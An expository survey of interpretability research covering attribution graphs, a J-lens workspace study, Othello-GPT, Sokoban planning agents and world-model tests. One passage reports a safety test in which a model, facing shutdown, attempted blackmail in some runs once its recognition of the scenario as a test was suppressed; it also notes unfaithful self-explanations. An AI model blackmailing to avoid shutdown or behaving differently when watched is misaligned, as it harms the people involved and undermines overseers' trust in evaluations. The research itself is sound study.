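Training favours the polysemantic neuron because it gives the lower loss. The pairing is arbitrary, since A is no more closely related to B than to C. This also weakens any inference that a model without superposition will have neurons that each represent one feature, although real models can combine evidence from many neurons that are active together.

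In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the weights instead, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced the great majority of the weights to exactly zero. Each neuron could then connect to only a few others, which made it harder to spread a concept over many neurons. For several simple tasks, they removed the parts of each model that the task didn't need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar loss.

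One circuit closes quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP, one neuron becomes active on any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the current position, where it raises the logit of the matching mark. This algorithm is close to what a programmer might write, and the circuit has few enough connections to check them all.

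For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also made a preliminary attempt to connect a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that the more readable sparse model could help explain the ordinary one.

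## What have analyses of language models revealed?

Ordinary language models also have attention heads that copy material from earlier in a text, like the one in the quotation-mark circuit. Researchers explained some of these heads several years before OpenAI trained its sparse models.

### Two circuits of attention heads

If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt", a language model will probably predict "Sally" next. Elhage and colleagues studied small transformers without MLPs and found that two attention heads in different layers can produce this behaviour together. The head in the earlier layer attends to the previous token. At "Sally", it adds a vector to the residual stream that identifies the preceding token as "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the head in the later layer attends to tokens that followed an earlier "Aunt", in this case "Sally", and raises their logits.

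Researchers call the later head an induction head. It continues any repeated pattern, even if the tokens don't make sense together, so after A B … A it predicts B. This method needs two layers because the later head matches on information that the earlier head has to move first.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads are responsible for much of in-context learning, a model's ability to use the earlier part of a prompt to predict the later part better. The heads form at about the time in training when this ability suddenly improves. Ablations supported the proposal in small models without MLPs, but for large models the evidence was mostly this timing. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head* points out that researchers still knew little about why a model develops several induction heads or how they depend on one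 another.

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied a task closer to everyday language. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should predict "Mary", the indirect object. The circuit they found uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these, including induction heads, detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others carry this information to the final position, where it makes a third set of heads attend less to "John" and copy "Mary" to the output.

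On average, the logit for the right name was 3.56 higher than for the wrong one, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all the other heads with averages, 87% of this difference remained. When they ablated the heads that copy the name, backup heads took over much of the copying, so relying on that ablation alone would have badly underestimated the original heads' contribution.

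Whole heads are coarse units of analysis, though, because one head can take part in many unrelated behaviours. Neither account explains much about what the MLPs contribute.

### How to build an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a method at Anthropic that traces individual features instead. It begins with a replacement model, in which a trained substitute takes over from the MLPs. The substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict what the MLPs will output rather than to reconstruct its own input:

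$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}\big),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the strengths of that layer's features, and $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Because of the sum, a feature in one layer can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and every later one.

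Using a cross-layer transcoder instead of a separate transcoder for each layer makes the graphs much shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version produced a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, while the cross-layer version merged them in the first layer. But the original model may have passed the information along such a chain, in which case the shorter graph misdescribes it.

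The replacement model is far from perfect. With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, which had 10 million features, its top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test prompts excluded those the original got wrong and easy ones, on which it was more than 80% confident. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

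To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct these errors by adding back the difference between each MLP's real output and the prediction, as an error node. They also fix the attention percentages and the rescaling factors at the values they had when the original model ran the prompt. The corrected model gives exactly the original's output, but only because the error nodes supply whatever the features missed. Error nodes have no inputs in the graph and no interpretation.

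With everything else fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the combined weight of all the direct routes from it to the target. The target's input is the sum of these products. Suppose a feature for saying "Austin" receives 6 from a feature for Texas, 3 from one for naming capitals and 1 from an error node. The graph then accounts for nine-tenths of its input.

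A short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Automatic pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes, and the pruned graph explains 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers must then group the remaining features with related meanings by hand. Since the resulting graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original. They test it by suppressing or exciting groups of features in the original model and checking whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

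### Recalling a fact in two steps

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered Austin. It could have memorised a sentence linking the two cities, or it could have worked out the state first.

The graph shows both kinds of route. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital and raise the logit of "Austin". The graph also has a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but those for naming a capital hardly changed. When they instead replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin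 would not produce that answer. The Texas neurons that Arora and colleagues found in Llama are evidence that a different model also uses the state as an intermediate step.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The model Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise the line and choose a rhyme only at the last word.

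These features affect the whole line. They help produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words before it to fit. In 25 other poems, they activated a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. In the couplet about the carrot, intervening at any token other than the line break had no effect on the last word.

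This is good evidence that the model can represent a later word and write towards it, but it is less clear how often it does so. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they investigated. For the others, they don't know whether the model wrote without representing a later word or the transcoder lacked the right features.

### Two paths to a sum

When Haiku adds 36 and 59, it computes the sum's approximate size and its last digit in parallel. On one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 59 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for a 6 and a 9 in the ones place activate a feature for that pair, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

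The feature for the pair is like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such entries before it can have a feature for the sum. Suppose one neuron or transcoder feature received separate contributions $p(x)$ and $q(y)$ from the two numbers and had to become active whenever they added up to 5. It would have to respond to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3. But

$$[p(1)+q(4)]+[p(2)+q(3)]=[p(1)+q(3)]+[p(2)+q(4)]$$

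If both brackets on the left are positive, at least one bracket on the right must be too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. An intermediate step avoids this problem.

When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the path for the last digit broke down, but the path for size was mostly unaffected. The model then answered 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6. These results are good evidence for the two paths, but the account doesn't predict exactly what happens when part of one fails.

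The model also uses the entry for 6 and 9 in text that doesn't look like addition. In an academic citation, the entry helps it predict a journal's publication year from the volume number and founding date. Replacing it with the entry for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. Goodfire likewise found one mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B that computes both 7 + 9 and the day two days after Friday.

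When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the graph shows no carrying. The researchers also computed the graph for this longer conversation and found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, separately from learning to add. A plausible explanation from the model is therefore poor evidence of how it reached its answer.

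Other researchers have described addition in language models differently. According to Ameisen and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how the models represent numbers and found components for a number's size and for its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100, consistent with the clock algorithm from modular addition. Haiku's features partly resemble high- and low-precision versions of that method, but some important ones, such as those for sums that start with certain digits, don't fit a description based on waves.

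### Counting characters to break a line

Many documents wrap their text at a fixed width. To continue one, a model has to break the line whenever

$$\text{length of the next word} > k-c$$

where $k$ is the width and $c$ is the number of characters already on the line. Tokens arrive as arbitrary labels that don't give their lengths, so the model must have learned those as well. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, tested Haiku on prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, it was reliably breaking lines in the right places.

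In the main example, the text had a line width of 50 characters, and its last line had reached 42. The next word, "aluminum.", would have taken 10 more, including the space before it, so the model started a new line. An attribution graph of this prediction included features that represented the number of characters in the line so far. One was active between 35 and 55 characters, for example, and another between 45 and 65. Ten such features covered the whole range. The average activations for the 150 possible counts lay along a single twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance.

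A curve makes the character count easier to compare with the line width than a straight line would, although a straight line would be a simpler representation. An attention head scores a match by multiplying a query by a key, and the product of two positions on a straight line grows as either increases. On a curve, the head can rotate one set of positions so that the score is highest when the count is slightly below the width. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break, and this attention signals that the line is nearly full. One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model adds the outputs of several heads that peak at different distances.

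The final decision, whether to break the line, is comparatively easy. Late in the model, the space left on the line and the length of the next word are represented along nearly perpendicular directions, and a flat boundary separates cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary ranked a case that needed a line break above one that didn't 91% of the time.

Many attention heads work together to count the characters since the last line break. Each head estimates the number of tokens since the break, multiplies it by the average token length of about four characters, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variance in the count, and 11 heads in the first two layers account for 97%.

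Deleting the six dimensions greatly increased the model's loss at line breaks and had little effect elsewhere. Replacing the part of the activation that represents a count of 42 characters with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. These tests make the account of the line-break circuit one of the most complete for a natural skill in a commercial model, although Gurnee and colleagues didn't work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines.

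Researchers studying how a language model breaks lines first used patching and probes without an attribution graph. They made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. The graph helped them find better ones, but it also split one curve into ten features and many connections, and the researchers had to notice that these belonged together. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* tested open-weight models on the same task and found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model breaks lines.

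### A workspace inside the model

A model that counts characters to wrap a line may not be able to report the count. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the J-lens, examined this difference between using information and reporting it. The study drew on global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain run unconsciously and share selected information through a workspace of limited capacity. The researchers looked for a set of representations with a similar role in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They made no claim about whether the model has experiences.

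The J-lens provides a direction in the residual stream for each token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a mixture of enough directions could reproduce any activation. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors that need only a few:

$$\sum_{t\in S}c_t v_t,\qquad c_t\ge 0,\quad |S|\le k$$

Here $v_t$ is the direction for token $t$, $S$ is a small set of tokens, and $k$ is usually no more than 25, an admittedly somewhat arbitrary limit. The J-space part of an activation is the vector of this form closest to it. This part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

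The study tested five properties, one of which is that the model should be able to report a representation in the workspace. When the researchers asked Sonnet to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer. Swapping its direction with that for "Rugby" changed the answer to rugby. Some effect was expected, because the lens is designed to find directions that lead to words. It is more informative that the rest of the model's representation of each concept had almost no effect on the report, even though it has over 90% of the variance.

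The model should also be able to change the contents on request. When Sonnet was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence and "orange" appeared in the lens. When it was told to work out $3^2-2$ while copying, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers. A concept appeared less often when Sonnet was told to ignore it than when it was told to think about it, but more often than when it was given no instruction.

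The contents should take part in reasoning. When a model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the lens, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time. Swapping the intermediate word worked best at earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has the answer, and it is evidence against the alternative explanation that the direction for "spider" already contains some "8".

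To find out how much of the effect belongs to the J-space, the researchers divided other representations of the same concepts into two parts and swapped each separately:

| What they swapped | New item among top five answers (naming task) | New answer ranked first (two-step questions) |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Everything else | 5% | 28% |
| Everything else, with the relevant J-space contents held fixed | 0% | 6% |

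Information outside the J-space could influence the answer by re-entering the J-space in a later layer. The intervention in the last row blocks that route by holding the J-space's contents fixed, which removes most of the remaining effect.

One representation should also serve many purposes. When the same swap replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent when asked for France's. Across 16 kinds of question, however, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The J-lens may have the wrong directions for small numbers, or the model may calculate with them elsewhere, so the evidence for this property is weaker than the evidence for two-step reasoning.

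Finally, routine processing should not need the workspace. When the researchers showed Sonnet a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in it, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Line-breaking gave an even clearer result. While the model was wrapping text, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When asked for the length of the line, the model answered 46, and the same swap changed this to 65. The model had the count in both cases, but the J-space influenced only its answer to the question.

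### What the model can do without it

The researchers then suppressed the J-space more generally by removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token over a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. Even when the band was wide, Sonnet was almost as good as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and grammar, and finding answers in a passage. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. It fell well below Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with its J-space intact, on analogies, summaries, translation, simple ciphers and writing sonnets. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them internally.

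This effect is large and selective, but "automatic" doesn't obviously describe the abilities that remain. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need the J-space. But performance on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell below Haiku's. Performance held up mostly on tasks that involve choosing or copying an answer and dropped mostly on tasks that involve producing one, so the kind of output may partly explain the difference. The researchers acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will use the J-space.

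Suppression also made models' accounts of their own processing flatter and more mechanical, and it had the same effect on their descriptions of a person waiting for bad news. The J-space therefore supports descriptions of experience in general, and the result can't show whether a model's reports about itself are accurate.

Reading these contents can help explain a model's behaviour in a safety test. In one test, Sonnet acted as an email assistant and read that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens while the model was still reading. When the researchers removed these and similar words, the model called the scenario a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. Recognising the test was one reason the model had not attempted blackmail, though it still made no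 attempt in the great majority of runs after the removal.

### Where the workspace is and how much it holds

The J-space behaves like a workspace from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model's layers. In these layers, the same concepts tend to persist across neighbouring tokens. In later layers, the lens mainly shows the next word.

These measures depend on the lens, so the researchers also looked for the starting point without it. They fed the model blends of two countries' embeddings in varying proportions and followed the activation through the layers. In early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From around layer 38, it settled near one country and switched abruptly to the other at a threshold. This supports the idea that something changes at that depth, regardless of what the lens can read in earlier layers.

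About 25 J-lens directions were typically active at once in the workspace layers, but several may represent the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present at any point across all the workspace layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the model read a list of 80 animals, the lens soon showed nearly all of them, including many the model had not yet reached. The model was evidently representing the category rather than remembering each animal separately.

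In parts of the workspace band, the weights of the next MLP also amplified these directions about ten times as strongly as random ones. Some attention heads specialise in copying them between tokens. When the researchers ablated 1% of the heads in the band, chosen for this copying, the rate at which the model could identify a concept they had inserted fell from 54% to 9%. The model's top prediction on ordinary text changed at only 5% of positions.

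The researchers think the J-lens captures the workspace only approximately. It is limited to single tokens and lists concepts without their relations, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might appear together without showing how they are connected. Some readings make no sense to a human. The study doesn't establish what causes a representation to enter the J-space, or when in training the J-space develops. The researchers also warn that a harmful behaviour could become automatic enough to bypass the J-space, so they don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring a model.

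### How much do these accounts cover?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and they say that even in these cases the findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In May 2025, Anthropic released tools for making the graphs on open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*), so others can examine cases other than the published ones. Neuronpedia has since published replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations.

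Some failures are predictable because the graphs take the attention percentages as given, so they don't explain why a head attends where it does. For the text about Aunt Sally, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It omits the match with "Aunt", which is the central step in an induction head and had been explained by researchers in 2021. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the label B in the question but omits how the model identified 1945 as correct. When a request for malware was written with scrambled capitals and spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

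No comparable percentage measures how much of a model's computation people understand. Variance is a poor guide to importance, because the J-space holds less than a tenth of the variance in the activations but has most of the influence on two-step answers. An explanation of one prompt also may not apply to another. Ameisen and colleagues collected 12 prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

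## Do networks learn models of their subject, and can people learn from them?

An internal model is a representation of a situation's state that a network uses to produce its output. The character count that Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps while wrapping text is a small example. The situation might be a line of text, a board game or a city. The training data often contain only sequences that the situation produced, such as lists of moves, and not the state itself.

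A network may not use the information a probe can read from it, so researchers also edit the represented state and check whether the output becomes correct for the edited state. They can also test the network's behaviour. Because many histories can lead to the same state, a network that relies on the state should continue all of them in the same way.

### An Othello board inside a language model

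In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps between two of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. Each token stood for one of the 60 squares where a player can move. Nothing in the input indicated that the squares form a grid or that discs have colours. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that one move can flip discs in several directions at once, so the latest moves alone don't reveal the position.

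After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network made an illegal top prediction only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, which shows that the network had not simply memorised games.

They then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best nonlinear probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, while similar probes on an untrained network were wrong about 26%. To test whether the network used this representation of the board, they adjusted its activations until the probe reported a different state for one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both missing and illegal moves. The predictions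 averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method also worked on boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. This is especially strong evidence, because the network can't have memorised what to do in positions that never occur.

Linear probes had error rates above 20%, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had been trained on the wrong categories. The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for "black", "white" and "empty".

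The gap arises because converting one code to the other is a version of exclusive-or, which no weighted sum can compute. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. The "mine" code also suits the task, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in those terms.

Editing became much simpler with the right encoding of the board. Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding one vector to the residual stream at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors. Erasing a disc left 0.02 errors. Some attention heads attended only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's, which is further evidence that the network tracks the game relative to the current player.

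The result holds for other networks. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same linear code even in a transformer with one layer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the game and report that all of them learned the board's layout, with very similar features.

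The network's internal board doesn't account for every prediction, though. From about the middle of a game, Othello-GPT often had the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so the network may take the shortcut of predicting empty squares. But editing the internal board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors. The network probably uses both methods at once.

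### Plans in a Sokoban player

Othello-GPT represents the current position, and a network that plays Sokoban also represents moves it has yet to make. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a network that learned the game from rewards alone and had no built-in component for simulating moves. Its three layers run three times before each move, and each layer keeps a grid of activations that matches the board. Forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7%, as if it used the time to plan.

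In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in an agent's network. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They trained a linear probe to predict which way a box would next leave a square, if at all, from the activations at that square alone. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move.

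Bush and colleagues could also change the agent's plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. When they edited the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of levels and, in a second set of levels, pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random vectors of similar size, the rates were about 28% and 4%.

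Those levels were handmade and simple. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used hard levels from a standard collection. A similar probe predicted the movement of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing the representation that the probe read changed a box's direction as intended in 49% of cases. Many of the failed edits would have pushed the box where it would be hard to use. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any that avoided an obvious trap, the figure rose to 82.5%. The agent sometimes walked in circles before an irreversible push, and its plan changed 60% faster during these circles, but the researchers found little evidence that the network compared several plans.

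A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), analysed the weights and showed how the network builds its routes. The researchers labelled the 96 channels of the hidden state, each a grid the size of the board, and found that 59 of them store routes. In a channel for "right", for example, a high value at a square means that a box or the agent will move right from there.

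The plan takes shape in several stages:

- Weights that respond to boxes, targets and the agent start short pieces of route next to them.
- Other weights extend each piece by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Weaker connections between channels let a route turn a corner.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The weights that extend a route also carry these values back along it, which erases a route that leads nowhere.
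- If two routes leave the same square in different directions, their channels inhibit each other until only the stronger one remains.

The researchers used this account to make changes that would have been hard to think of from the agent's behaviour alone. The agent had trained only on 10×10 boards, but multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 stabilised longer routes and let it solve a 40×40 level. The account also explains why the agent prefers short routes, although its route channels contain no measure of length. A short route usually connects a box to a target first and then suppresses the alternatives. The researchers could use this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

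Ablations support the labels. Erasing what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Editing route channels also controlled the agent better than editing with the earlier probes, which had partly relied on channels that only correlated with the plan. The researchers describe their account as partial, and 21 channels have no label, but the researchers found the same main components in four other networks trained from different random starts.

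The competition between routes is a way of choosing among plans, and the 2024 study had not found one. It is still an unusual form of search, because the network doesn't calculate each route's total reward and pick the highest.

### Good directions from a bad map

Networks can also predict very well without a coherent model of their subject. Checking whether each predicted move in a game is legal is a weak test for such a model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a variant of Connect 4 played on a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows. Players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full, so a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

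They therefore proposed tests based on longer continuations. If two histories lead to the same state, the network should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should accept some continuations after one history that it rejects after the other.

Their main example was Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. They trained transformers on directions between two points, such as "north, east, east". One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed, and a third from random walks. Later, they added detours by sometimes replacing a network's predicted turn with another legal one.

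| Training routes | Probe identifies the current intersection | Treats equivalent histories alike (1 is perfect) | Valid journeys without detours | Valid journeys with a 10% chance of a detour at each turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

All three networks predicted a legal next turn almost every time. The one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of points, but it became useless after a few unexpected turns.

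Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions. Even the map from the network trained on random walks had streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers. Occasional mistakes can't explain this, because when the researchers added random mistakes to correct directions at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan's.

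The same tests gave different results for two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games did well and still produced nearly perfect games when the researchers forced it to make different moves. The version that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games usually treated openings differently even when they led to the same board, and it broke down as soon as the researchers forced other moves.

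### Orbits without Newton's law

A year later, Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) whether a network that predicts planetary orbits also learns the force that produces them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

According to Newton, the gravitational force between a planet and the sun is

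$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The researchers trained the network further on examples of the correct force and had it predict the rest. They then used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. For five different samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, all of them nonsensical. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. A model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

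Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, offer an explanation. When the time step $\Delta t$ is short, a planet's next position is approximately

$$\mathbf r(t+\Delta t)\approx 2\mathbf r(t)-\mathbf r(t-\Delta t)+\frac{\mathbf F(t)}{m}\,\Delta t^2$$

where $m$ is the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A network that receives only the latest two positions therefore has to calculate something equivalent to the force. A network that receives a long history can instead fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it. Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them.

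Liu and colleagues trained transformers on simulated orbits with different lengths of history and probed them for both kinds of quantity. The score is the proportion of variation that a linear probe recovers:

| Positions available to the network | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks with longer histories also predicted more accurately, because fitting a whole orbit is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy therefore doesn't push these networks toward Newton's description. This evidence comes from probes, so it doesn't show that each network uses the quantity it represents best. Even a probe score of 0.9 shows only that the force can largely be read from the activations.

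Liu and colleagues found another obstacle in the network that Vafa and colleagues had trained. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn that neighbouring tokens stand for neighbouring places. It learned this only roughly, which would make any distance it calculated from the tokens inaccurate.

### How can both results hold?

Training rewards a network for representing whatever improves its predictions on the training data. In random games of Othello, almost any legal position can occur, and any disc may determine which moves are legal. Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so a network trained on them isn't penalized for being unable to recover from one. An ellipse and the planet's position on it are enough to predict an orbit. The network with a long history apparently does model the orbit, though in Kepler's terms.

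Editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board shows that the network uses it for the task it learned, whereas Vafa and colleagues' 2025 test checks whether a network relies on the same state when it learns something new. They gave arbitrary labels to Othello boards, trained networks on a few examples, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to different games that led to the same board. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had already learned the game scored 0.70 and one that started from scratch scored 0.71.

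These results are consistent with the editing experiments. The activations can contain the order of the moves as well as the board, and further training may use either. When the researchers trained other networks to output the whole board, many of the boards were wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the true board. The networks had recovered "enough of" the board for their original task.

We can't infer from accurate predictions that a network has the model a human expert would use, or from failure on a new task that it has no model.

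### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

In all these cases, the researchers knew what to look for because they already knew the rules, the map or the law. Learning something new from a network is harder. Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation from a network trained on orbits, but they had built Newton's laws of motion into the network, and physicists had known the law of gravitation for over three centuries.

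Chess offers a better chance of finding something people don't know. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without human games, and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that represent unfamiliar chess concepts. For example, they looked for a direction that separates the line of play AlphaZero preferred from alternatives it rated lower. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to another network and it contained information that human games lacked.

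The last step was to teach the concepts to people. According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, the pupils were the grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They first looked for the best continuation in positions chosen to illustrate the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions illustrating the same concepts. All four scored higher in the final phase than in the first.

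With only four people, luck could explain the result. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all four would have risen one time in 16. The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in ordinary positions might have improved just as much by getting used to the exercise and to AlphaZero's style. The final positions might also have been slightly easier.

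The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that after seeing some of AlphaZero's solutions, very strong players got better at finding others. It doesn't establish that the extracted concepts caused the improvement, or that the grandmasters would play better in tournaments. Comparing these lessons with lessons on randomly chosen AlphaZero moves would be a much better test of the concepts.

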